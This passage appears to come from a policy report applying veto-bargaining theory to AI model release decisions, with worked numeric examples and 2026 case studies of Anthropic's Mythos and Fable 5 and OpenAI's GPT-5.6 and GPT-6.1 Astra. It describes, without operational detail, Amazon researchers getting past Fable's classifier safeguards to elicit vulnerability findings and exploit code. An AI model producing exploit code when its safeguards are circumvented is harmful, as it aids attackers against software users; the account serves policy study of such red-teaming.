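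This theorem applies poorly to a release that needs the consent of a developer, an evaluator and a regulator, because there are only three parties and their uncertainty is mostly about a danger they share. It is a more serious warning for a treaty under which dozens of countries could each block a release, particularly if their main concerns were their own industries or security.

### When blocking is the right outcome

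Blocking the model from which one agency gains 3 and the other loses 1 wastes a combined gain of 2 by Ginzburg's measure. Bouton and colleagues use a stricter measure, which requires that nobody end up worse off, and by that measure the losing agency is right to block the model.

The choice between these measures depends on the kind of loss. If the finance agency would only have to spend more on software, adding up the gains and losses seems reasonable, and a payment might settle the matter. If the health agency's loss consists of patients harmed when hospital systems fail, a larger gain for the banks does not help those patients. The developer would also be a poor judge of how much the harm to patients should count.

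Deciding before anyone knows who will lose may be fair when all the parties are equally ignorant. But if the developer already knows that the hospitals are exposed and keeps quiet until the health agency has consented, it has obtained that consent by withholding the fact that would have changed the decision. A hospital that knows about a weakness can also try to repair it. If the repair removes the whole loss at no cost to the health agency, the agency no longer has a reason to block the release.

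Letting the more cautious party prevail can also serve both sides when they disagree only about how far to go. In *Veto players, policy change, and institutional design*, Dragu and Simpson study two veto players who want change in the same direction but don't know exactly what the other prefers. Adopting the policy preferred by the player closer to the status quo maximises their welfare. A developer and a regulator that both want wider access to a model are in a similar position, though the result doesn't count the welfare of anyone outside the negotiation.

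A veto protects the people at risk only if its holder acts on their behalf. A regulator that expects to be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay may refuse a model that those people would accept. For example, patients might tolerate some risk to hospital networks in exchange for faster diagnoses. One check is to ask whether the people at risk would also refuse if they saw the same evidence. People who would have benefited from a blocked model have less protection, because nobody needs their consent to block it.

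## Changing the proposal when evidence does not settle it

A veto usually blocks one proposal. A regulator that refuses to let a developer sell a model to everyone may still agree to let a hundred vetted companies use it, or accept a version that declines cybersecurity work. If the parties still disagree about whether the model is within a limit after seeing the evidence, the developer can change its proposal.

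### Asking for less

In the running example, one clean result leaves a 2.3% chance that the model is dangerous, and the regulator, whose limit is 2%, blocks full release. Suppose that limited access would cut the possible harm by three quarters and the benefit by half. The regulator's h is 49 times its b, so its tolerance rises to 0.5b/(0.5b + 0.25h) = 3.9%, and it consents. The evaluator's tolerance also rises, from 5% to 9.5%. If a safe full release is worth 1 to each party, the limited release is worth 0.21 to the regulator and 0.47 to the developer, while both would get 0 if the only options were full release and no release.

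The evidence still matters, because at 10%, before any test, the regulator would refuse even limited access. A clean result is not enough for full release, but it does lead the regulator to accept limited access.

| Test results | Belief | Accepts full release? | Accepts limited release? | Regulator's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | No | No | No release |
| One clean | 2.3% | No | Yes | Limited |
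| Two clean | 0.5% | Yes | Yes | Full |
| One flag | 64% | No | No | No release |
| One flag, then three clean | 1.6% | Yes | Yes | Limited |

A restriction raises the regulator's tolerance only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. If it halved both, the limit would stay at 2%. The limited release passes as long as no more than 44% of the harm remains, so the estimate that one quarter would remain could be quite wrong without changing the decision. The estimate could also be wrong in a more important way, because selling only to companies that can pay keeps out hobbyists, but a state-backed hacking group can set up a company.

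The developer might prefer to run a second test, because the chance of two clean results and a full release is worth 0.91 to it, about twice as much as limited access. But it can have both if it offers limited access during the second test.

Limited access also raises the developer's tolerance from 20% to 33%, which creates a risk for the regulator. If the second test raises a flag, the belief rises to 27%, still below the developer's limit, so the developer will want to continue the limited release. If withdrawal needs everyone's consent, the regulator cannot end a release it would never have approved on that evidence. It can avoid this by granting permission that expires on a fixed date unless all the parties renew it, so that disagreement ends the release.

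### Who makes the offer

The model that failed one test and then passed three still carries a 1.6% risk. Full release is worth 0.18 to the regulator, and limited release is worth 0.29. If the developer asks for full release and the regulator can only accept or refuse, the regulator accepts. If the regulator could attach conditions, it would choose limited release, and the developer would get 0.48 instead of 0.92.

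Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out this kind of bargaining in 1978. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) describes Romer and Rosenthal's framework, in which one party, knowing what the other wants, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and the other accepts it or keeps the status quo. The proposer can then push its demands almost to the point where the veto holder would block them. A regulator that can veto but cannot propose conditions therefore has much less influence than people might expect from its title.

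The regulator may threaten a veto before the developer makes its proposal, in order to get a better one. Steven Matthews studied such threats in 1989. Suppose the risk in the running example is again 2.3%, and the developer doesn't know the regulator's limit. A regulator with a limit of 2% would veto full release, so it means its threat. One with a limit of 4% prefers full release to limited release and has no reason to threaten. One with a limit of 3% would accept full release but prefers limited release, so it bluffs. The developer should propose full release despite the threat if it thinks a regulator that makes one is more than about 53% likely to be bluffing. Otherwise it should propose limited release.

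Ali and colleagues point out that when a proposer can make another offer, a veto holder may reject a proposal it likes better than the status quo because it expects a better one to follow. At 1.6%, the regulator might turn down full release and wait for the developer to request limited access. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence about the regulator's limit than it looks. Ali and colleagues also find one pattern of behaviour in which the proposer starts with large demands but compromises so quickly that the veto holder gets roughly what it wants, unless its wishes are extreme.

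They also find a way for the proposer to avoid this, which they call leapfrogging. Put policies on a line, with the status quo at 0 and the proposer's ideal at 1. The veto holder's ideal is either 0.4 or 0.6, and each side's loss is the distance from its ideal. The proposer could offer 0.8, which either type would accept, or it could open with a modest 0.2. The type at 0.4 accepts 0.2. The type at 0.6 likes 0.2 no better than 1, so it can refuse if it expects 1 to come next and doesn't mind a short wait. After a refusal, the proposer knows it faces the type at 0.6 and has no reason to propose less than 1. Opening with 0.2 is better for the proposer than offering 0.8 if it thinks the type at 0.6 is more than 75% likely.

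Leapfrogging in AI releases would require a regulator that rejects a narrow release because it wants a wider one. A health agency that wants every hospital to have a model might do that, but a regulator worried mainly about danger would not. The quick compromise therefore seems more likely. Ali and colleagues show that either pattern can occur under the same rules, depending on what the parties expect of each other.

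### A release that nobody blocks

Once the developer has found terms that nobody vetoes, it still cannot infer that everyone supports the release. Van Elteren and Kleshnina separate three responses to a proposal under consensus: support, standing aside and veto. The official record of a party standing aside looks the same whether the party mildly favours the proposal but would suffer for saying so in public, mildly opposes it but would gain nothing from blocking it, or strongly opposes it but fears losing future cooperation.

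An evaluator that allows a limited release may later block the full release. Minutes that record how each party responded to each version would help everyone predict the next decision.

Their model also shows how the freedom to change a proposal can weaken a threat. Suppose a developer warns that it will stop cooperating on anything that matters if the regulator blocks full release. The warning may be believable if the only alternatives are full release and an empty gesture. But if the developer can also ask for limited access, it would rather do that than carry out its threat. In one example, where demands lie on a scale from 0 to 1, the threat supports a demand of 0.9 when the proposer has no middle option, but only 0.5 passes when any proposal is possible.

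The Antarctic Treaty meetings adopted 80% of revisions at once, but only 38% of new proposals. Adjusting for the period, the agenda item and whether the proposal concerned a particular site reduces this gap from 42 points to 28. The gap narrows much further with time. Among proposals that sought a formal instrument and that van Elteren and Kleshnina could follow up, 97% of revisions and 83% of new proposals succeeded within two meetings. The adjusted gap is then about 10 points, and two alternative ways of matching the documents give smaller gaps that could be zero. The rule may delay new arrangements more than it prevents them. Only 7% of new proposals ended in recorded disagreement, while the meetings put off or referred 30%.

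In some cases, proposers found terms that passed. A plan for a protected area in the Ross Sea, first proposed in 2012, went through several revisions that met China's concerns in 2015 and Russia's in 2016, and the area was then approved. Supporters of a similar area off East Antarctica had cut their proposal from seven zones to three by 2015 but still had no agreement ten years later. China has opposed special protection for emperor penguins as a species since 2022, but in 2025 it co-sponsored a revised plan for one of their colonies.

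This carries over to AI only in part. A new version of an approved model resembles a revision, and regulators will probably approve it more readily than an unfamiliar kind of system. But a revised management plan for a penguin colony is usually a small change, while an updated model can have a dangerous skill that its predecessor lacked. Regulators therefore learn little about the risk from whether a request is for an update or a new system. Blocking a revision also does little harm in the Antarctic, where the old plan can stay in force, but a developer whose update is blocked keeps selling the old model, even if the update was meant to fix a fault in it.

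### Making safeguards worth paying for

A developer can also offer more safeguards instead of asking for less. Suppose an untested model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and each layer of safeguards halves the remaining risk but lowers the developer's payoff by 0.3 times the value of a safe release.

| Strictest veto holder's limit | Layers needed | Risk at release | Value to the developer | What happens |
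|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 10% | 0.50 | Release without safeguards |
| 5% | 1 | 5% | 0.45 | Release with one layer |
| 2% | 3 | 1.25% | 0.04 | Release with three layers |
| 1% | 4 | 0.6% | −0.23 | No safeguards and no release |

Without any vetoes, the developer would add no layers, because the first costs slightly more than it is worth to the developer. The evaluator's veto makes the developer add one layer, and the regulator's makes it add three. If a veto holder sets a limit of 1%, the developer gives up and adds none. The most useful limit in this example is therefore a strict one that the developer would still choose to meet.

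Hirsch and Shotts (2025), in *Veto Players and Policy Development*, find a similar pattern in a model of legislatures. Two rivals on opposite sides of an issue can each draft a policy and work to improve its quality, which everyone values. A centrist then picks a draft, which either of two veto players can reject. A somewhat extreme veto player can help the centrist, because a rival who badly wants change has to produce a good draft to win that player's consent. Nobody drafts anything if the veto players are very extreme, while very moderate ones only weaken the competition between the two sides, which leaves the centrist worse off than having no veto players.

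The benefit arises only when the status quo is far from what the centrist wants, so that somebody is eager to replace it. If quality is hard enough to produce, very extreme veto players do harm whatever the status quo is. The model also assumes that the veto player values the same kind of quality as everybody else, so in AI, better safeguards can win over a regulator worried about hacking but not one that objects to lost jobs.

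Hirsch and Shotts compare the model with the US Senate, where the members whose votes can end a filibuster have moved apart politically since the 1970s. Both parties once put serious work into drafting bills. Later only the majority did, and then the result was largely stalemate. This history fits the model, but many other changes in those decades could also explain it. The model's account of competition also applies poorly to AI, because rival developers compete for customers and seldom ask a regulator to choose between their safety plans.

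### Learning from a small release

A limited release can provide evidence as well as serve as a compromise. Suppose the regulator allows limited access to an untested model for the first tenth of its useful life, and real use reveals as much as one of the usual tests. Suppose also that benefits and harms arrive evenly over time. At a 10% risk, the regulator loses just under 0.08 on average from the trial itself. But 87.5% of models pass, and keeping those on limited access for the rest of their lives is worth just over 0.16. The regulator therefore consents to a trial even when it would refuse the same model permanent limited access.

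A laboratory test that revealed the same thing would be even better, since it would expose nobody. A trial is justified when it reveals something that only real users can show. The calculation also depends on harm building up slowly. If a dangerous model did all its damage on the first day, the trial would leave the regulator about 0.8 worse off on average.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) that has not been peer reviewed, argues for this kind of trial. In its model, a regulator either permits full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. The chance of learning something from μ users is (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes learning certain and α is below 1, so each additional user raises the chance by less. If α is one half, a trial with a quarter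 of κ users has a 50% chance of learning something. The developer would choose a larger trial than the regulator would, because it bears little of the harm to others and expects less harm. If nobody can reverse a release, a trial has no purpose, and the regulator should permit only systems whose expected benefits already exceed their expected harm.

The paper says that when it was first presented, many people found it implausible that a company would restrict its own release to learn about risks to society. It cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a company doing this. British financial regulators introduced similar trials, called regulatory sandboxes, in 2015, and more than 50 regulators now use them.

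### Approval, withdrawal and liability

A government can require approval before release, order a withdrawal afterwards, or make the developer pay for the harm it causes.

| Tool | What speaks for it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | It can prevent harm that nobody could reverse or pay for | The regulator decides when it knows least |
| Ordered withdrawal | The regulator can use evidence from real use | It cannot recall published weights |
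| Liability | The developer has to act on what it knows, even if the regulator doesn't know it | The developer may be too optimistic or unable to pay |

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model a regulator that can block an activity or allow it and watch the results. In their model, the regulator should block only if it expects net harm and reversal would be costly enough. Otherwise, allowing the activity gives the regulator information it can still use.

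In the running example, suppose the developer releases a model fully at a 10% risk, and the regulator learns whether it is dangerous after a tenth of its useful life. By then, a dangerous model would have done harm equal to the value of 4.9 safe releases. Allowing the release is better than blocking it if the loss from withdrawing a dangerous model is less than the value of 4.1 safe releases. If the truth took a quarter of the model's life to emerge, the regulator should block the release even if withdrawal caused no loss.

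The developer can influence that cost. When American and European authorities approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, the European Commission thought that combining the two services would be technically difficult. Facebook later combined much of them, and Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that this made a break-up more expensive. An AI developer that expects a review might similarly rush to make customers dependent on its model. A regulator that plans to rely on withdrawal should therefore limit how far a new model can spread before the review.

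Later review can also deter useful projects, since a company may not invest in something that a regulator could soon undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find cases in which a regulator does better by promising not to reconsider its decision, or to be lenient if it does. That promise looks unwise for an AI model that might help someone make a pathogen. In their analysis, later review can also lead companies to behave better, because they want to avoid a reversal.

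Liability could make the veto unnecessary, but only if the developer can pay for the harm and recognizes the risk. If the developer would lose 49 times what it gains from a safe release, its limit would fall to 2%, the same as the regulator's, and it would make the same decision as the regulator whenever they agreed on the risk. If its own losses plus everything it could pay came to only 14 times that gain, its limit would be 6.7%. Even with a limit of 2%, a developer will release a model if it puts the risk at 1% and the regulator puts it at 5%.

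Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax paid in advance could correct for such optimism if the regulator knew what the developer believed. But a developer that reports its own beliefs would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that required trials and approval do better than either kind of payment. This conclusion depends on measuring success by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If the optimistic developer is right about the risk, the same policy holds back safe models.

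*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) makes a more detailed comparison. In its model, a company tests a product until it releases it or gives up, and everyone keeps learning about the product once it is on sale. The results depend heavily on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. If the company captures all the benefit, full liability leads it to make the ideal decisions. If it captures only half, full liability makes it too cautious. For example, with harm of 49 and a benefit to the company of 0.5, the company would accept at most a 1% chance that the product is harmful, while society would accept 2%. Charging the company for half the harm raises its limit to 2%, but it then has only half of society's stake in getting the answer right, so it tests too little.

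An order to withdraw a product leaves the company better off than liability does, even if both end sales at the same level of risk, because the company doesn't have to pay damages for the period before withdrawal. Henry and colleagues find that this makes the company more willing to keep testing a doubtful product. If testing is cheap, the company also releases a promising product earlier. They prefer to combine approval, liability and withdrawal when few of the benefits go to outsiders. When many do, as with vaccines, they would drop liability and make approval easier so that companies don't give up on the product.

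In practice, regulators rely mainly on clinical trials for drugs, while aircraft go through a quicker approval and liability matters more. The aircraft example is a reason to be wary of treating this pattern as advice. American authorities certified the Boeing 737 MAX 394 days after its first flight, under a system that left many approvals to the industry, and two of the aircraft crashed.

The theory suggests treating hosted AI models and published weights differently. A developer that charges for access captures a good part of the benefit, so liability should distort its decisions less. A developer that gives away the weights captures little of it, which by this reasoning favours less liability. But nobody can withdraw published weights, and in Henry and colleagues' model, withdrawal limits the damage of a lenient approval. That leaves a strict decision before release as the main protection.

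### Writing the rules in advance

Before any test, the parties can agree which results will lead to which terms. In the running example, the regulator could announce that it will allow full release at a risk below 1.3%, limited release up to 3.9% and no release above that. The developer could then judge whether another test is worth running, and neither side could change its standard after seeing the result. But a developer can design a test to produce a result just within a published limit, so a regulator that publishes its limits should also choose the tests.

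Fixed positions can also delay agreement when everyone has a veto. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models negotiators who divide a fixed sum and can each declare the smallest share they will accept. Each declaration binds only with some probability. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone makes the toughest possible demand. Three negotiators then reach a deal only if at least two declarations fail to bind. If each binds half the time, half of the rounds end without a deal. If two votes are enough, the delay disappears, because the proposer can leave out whoever demands the most.

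Leaving out the strictest party would be a poor way to speed up a decision about danger, since that party may have good reasons for its limit. Unlike a demand for money, a safety limit can backfire if exaggerated. In the safeguards example, a regulator with a true limit of 2% gains 0.38 from the three layers, but it would get nothing if it claimed a limit of 1%. The parties can make exaggeration harder by requiring each veto holder to show the estimates of harm and benefit behind its limit.

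*Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) finds that a regulator that will be judged in hindsight may limit or delay approval even when it isn't waiting for new information. A deadline prevents endless delay, but its effect depends on what happens when time runs out and on who makes the last offer. Ali and colleagues observe that a short negotiation strengthens the proposer, because a final offer is believable when there is no time for another. If the deadline leaves the regulator with one request for full release and no chance to make a counteroffer, the regulator will accept terms that it could have improved. A better default after one clean result, if the regulator has confirmed it, would be limited access that expires.

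A veto holder should also have to give its reason. The developer can then tell whether to offer another test, a different laboratory or a narrower release. The Ross Sea plan passed after its sponsors dealt with particular objections, although the East Antarctic plan shows that revisions don't always satisfy an objector. A regulator might still give a false reason, but if the developer met the stated objection and the regulator refused again, the regulator would have to explain why.

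Reasons and thresholds are of little use if the developer hides the result that matters. Rules that protect good-faith reports from lawsuits remove one motive for hiding results. These rules should protect only the report and leave the developer liable for harm, because liability can also encourage openness. Henry and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a drug's approval should protect its maker from lawsuits. Opponents of protection argued that the threat of lawsuits leads companies to disclose problems and withdraw harmful drugs sooner. The US Supreme Court protected the makers of approved medical devices in 2008 but allowed lawsuits over approved drugs in 2009.

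Limited release can add to this protection. Take the developer that privately sees a flag after two clean public results, which puts the risk at 7.3%. If it discloses the flag, the regulator blocks full release, and the developer loses 0.63 of the value of a safe release. Suppose instead that the regulator has promised to consider a very narrow release, with a quarter of the benefit and 5% of the harm of full release. The regulator accepts a risk of up to 9.3% for such a release, so it consents, and the developer keeps 0.22. By disclosing, the developer now loses 0.42. If the regulator discovers one hidden flag in ten, the penalty needed to deter hiding falls from 6.3 times the value of a safe release to 4.2 times.

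## Applying the steps to release decisions from 2023 to 2026

Under the voluntary commitments of 2023, AI companies decided when to release their models. In 2026, American officials began to intervene in particular releases. Four decisions from that year have enough of a public record to examine. For each, we can ask who could block the change, what would happen without agreement, who held the evidence, how much of it they shared, and what changed the outcome.

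The dates and official letters are fairly reliable, but the accounts of motives come mostly from anonymous officials and company insiders, who had reasons to make their own side look good.

### Widening access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but didn't offer it to the public, because the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their own systems. The company then added about 40 more in consultation with US security agencies and called the programme Project Glasswing.

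At the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos. Administration officials told the company they disagreed with the plan, as Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. If the two sides failed to agree, organisations that already had access would keep it and the others would have to wait.

The officials objected to the security risk of a model that can attack software. They also objected that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks about adding more organisations were continuing (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). No safety test could have answered the objection about capacity.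 Anthropic could have answered it with its capacity figures, but it is not publicly known whether it showed them to officials.

Within weeks of the refusal, according to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic may have found more capacity or chosen the organisations more carefully, or officials may have changed their minds about the risk.

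Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Press accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

These additions show how limited the government's informal veto was, since Anthropic could widen access first and tell officials afterwards. But doing so damaged officials' trust in the company. According to Washington Post reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next launch.

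### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted Glasswing partners could use it.

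Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic couldn't tell from the lack of objection how much risk officials would accept.

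Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

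Amazon was in the position of an evaluator that can flag a problem but not veto a release, and it reported its finding to someone who could act on it. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem, which makes its warning easier to believe. Amazon could still have been wrong about how serious the finding was. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking capabilities of all the leading models, but the government acted against only one company.

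Early on 12 June, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, but failed. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required government approval before any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

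That morning, Fable could stay in use while the two sides disagreed, but by evening the directive kept it offline until the government agreed to its return. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic complied anyway, so the limits of those powers remain unclear.

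### What the Amazon finding showed

The two sides disagree about what happened before the directive. David Sacks, who advises the administration, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). A source close to Anthropic said the company received no details and never refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Both accounts could be mostly true if Anthropic was willing to fix a fault but not to take down its main product within 90 minutes over a finding it considered minor.

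Anthropic's complaint about the lack of reasons is better documented, because the company published it the same evening. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company had to work out for itself which report had caused the directive, though it had already seen one that it believed was the basis.

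On Anthropic's evidence, the finding was less alarming than the response to it suggests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the code demonstrating the exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask.

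If testers can find a bypass like this in nearly any model, finding one is weak evidence that a particular model is dangerous. In the running example, suppose testers would find one in every dangerous model and in 95% of safe ones. Finding one would then raise the estimated risk only from 10% to 10.5%.

Officials reasonably replied, though, that a bypass matters more when the model behind the safeguards is stronger. Someone who gets past Fable's safeguards might gain hacking skills like those of Mythos, which an older model could not provide. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

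Anthropic's answer depends on what it calls a safety margin, which means setting the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic says Amazon's technique unlocked only routine defensive work within this margin and exposed none of the model's exceptional skills.

The main question is therefore whether a technique that gets a model to comply with a harmless request could be adapted to harmful ones. The comparison with weaker models doesn't answer that question, because it covers only what Amazon got out of Fable. We would learn more from a serious attempt to extend the technique to dangerous requests.

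According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security experts think this is impossible with current models, and Anthropic agrees that it probably is. If officials had held to that demand, no test could have satisfied them. By 16 June, the talks had reached an impasse.

### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use the model again (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risk that the model would reach people who should not have it, and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He also kept the right to change the list at any time (Axios,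 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The restrictions on Fable stayed in force.

The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials cared about who was using the model as well as its safeguards.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Researchers from CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the researchers agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has reportedly stopped issuing public reports, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of those tests.

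Lutnick also listed conditions in his letter ending the controls, which Reuters saw and DW described. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

### Evidence, a better proposal or a bargain?

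The public record offers some support for three explanations of why the government acted and then relented.

| Explanation | What supports it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence changed officials' view of the risk | They acted a day after Jassy's call, and CAISI tested the safeguards before the controls ended | Weaker models could match what Amazon got from Fable, and CAISI reportedly praised the old safeguards too |
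| Anthropic offered a safer release | Mythos 5 returned to an approved list of users, and Fable returned with a new classifier | Why the government also wanted promises about future models |
| The two sides struck a bargain | Anthropic made commitments, and Lutnick could reimpose the controls | Whether officials wanted those commitments from the start |

New evidence explains the start of the episode better than its end, and may not fully explain even the start. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The National Security Agency had also wanted controls before Amazon found anything. Amazon's report may therefore have given officials a reason to impose controls that some of them already favoured. An approved list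 of Mythos users would address the suspicion about China, but a better classifier for Fable would not.

The changed proposal fits Lutnick's official explanation for the partial clearance, that appropriate safeguards were in place. It also fits the final step, when Fable came back with the new classifier. But if Anthropic is right that the Amazon technique was harmless, blocking it made Fable only slightly safer, and the classifier may have mattered more as a visible response to the objection. The classifier fails in a small fraction of cases, which also suggests that officials had given up any demand for perfect safeguards.

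Bargaining best explains the promises about future models, which do little to make Fable 5 itself safer. Anthropic promised early government access to models and their safeguards, dedicated research teams, and computing power for government testing. Some of this continued existing work, since the company had been testing models with government partners for nearly two years. Bove points out that Anthropic relies on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reasons to make concessions, though this doesn't prove that it made them for those reasons.

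President Trump said in an interview released on 19 June that he didn't see Anthropic as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" (Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026)). The controls on Fable stayed in force for another 11 days. The delay is weak evidence that fear of the model wasn't the only reason for keeping them, although Trump was talking about the company, not Fable's safeguards.

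The most plausible account combines all three. The Amazon report set off the crisis among officials who already distrusted Anthropic, and a package of tighter safeguards, approved users and promises ended it. The dates of CAISI's tests would help show which part mattered most. If officials already knew that the old safeguards had done well and still waited for Anthropic's promises, bargaining probably mattered most. But if they lifted the controls as soon as the new classifier passed, the change to Fable probably mattered more.

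The episode also led Anthropic to propose a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers more than existing tools do, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, or was easy to find. Anthropic would give Amazon's finding a low score on the first measure. Governments should be cautious about adopting a scale that developers write for themselves.

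### GPT-5.6: approval that officially didn't exist

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The Information reported that on 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that only a small group of partners would get the model at first, because the government had requested it. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology policy had made the request. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

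The limited preview began on 26 June, with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's public account, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. That statement would be true even if officials only knew the partners' names, whereas the memo implies that they could refuse a customer.

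OpenAI held most of the evidence, but before the preview it showed officials what the models could do. It also published some results. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest model, Sol, found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety framework. The company acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way someone might use a model.

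CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not specify them (Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He had told staff in June that he hoped for a wide release a couple of weeks after the preview, so the tests and changes don't seem to have affected the timetable much, though they may have altered the model or its safeguards.

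OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government, but a White House official denied that the government had given one. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official added that all testing and meetings were voluntary.

This is largely right as a statement of the law, because Executive Order 14409 does not require companies to get approval. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick had written on X that the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His post doesn't contradict the denial about GPT-5.6, because Fable was under export controls and did need approval.

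The denial is harder to reconcile with Altman's memo, or with a source's claim that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved GPT-5.6. The simplest explanation is that officials had no legal power to refuse, but OpenAI didn't want to risk ignoring them. The company described the limited preview as the strongest path to a broad release and said it didn't want such reviews to become permanent. The test used earlier for a veto was whether a developer would release over a body's objection. By that test, the White House probably had an informal veto for those two weeks.

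Anthropic refused an informal request on 12 June, while OpenAI agreed to one less than two weeks later. The action against Fable may have made the second request more persuasive. The day after Fable went offline, a person familiar with the case predicted to Axios that companies would not dare to defy the White House. But OpenAI had already been working with officials before Fable went offline. Officials also asked much less of OpenAI, which only had to delay a wider launch, than of Anthropic, which would have had to withdraw a product already in use. Even without any threat, we would expect a developer to resist a withdrawal more strongly than a delay.

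### GPT-6.1 Astra: OpenAI blocks itself

In September, OpenAI used its own veto. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but said on the 28th that it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

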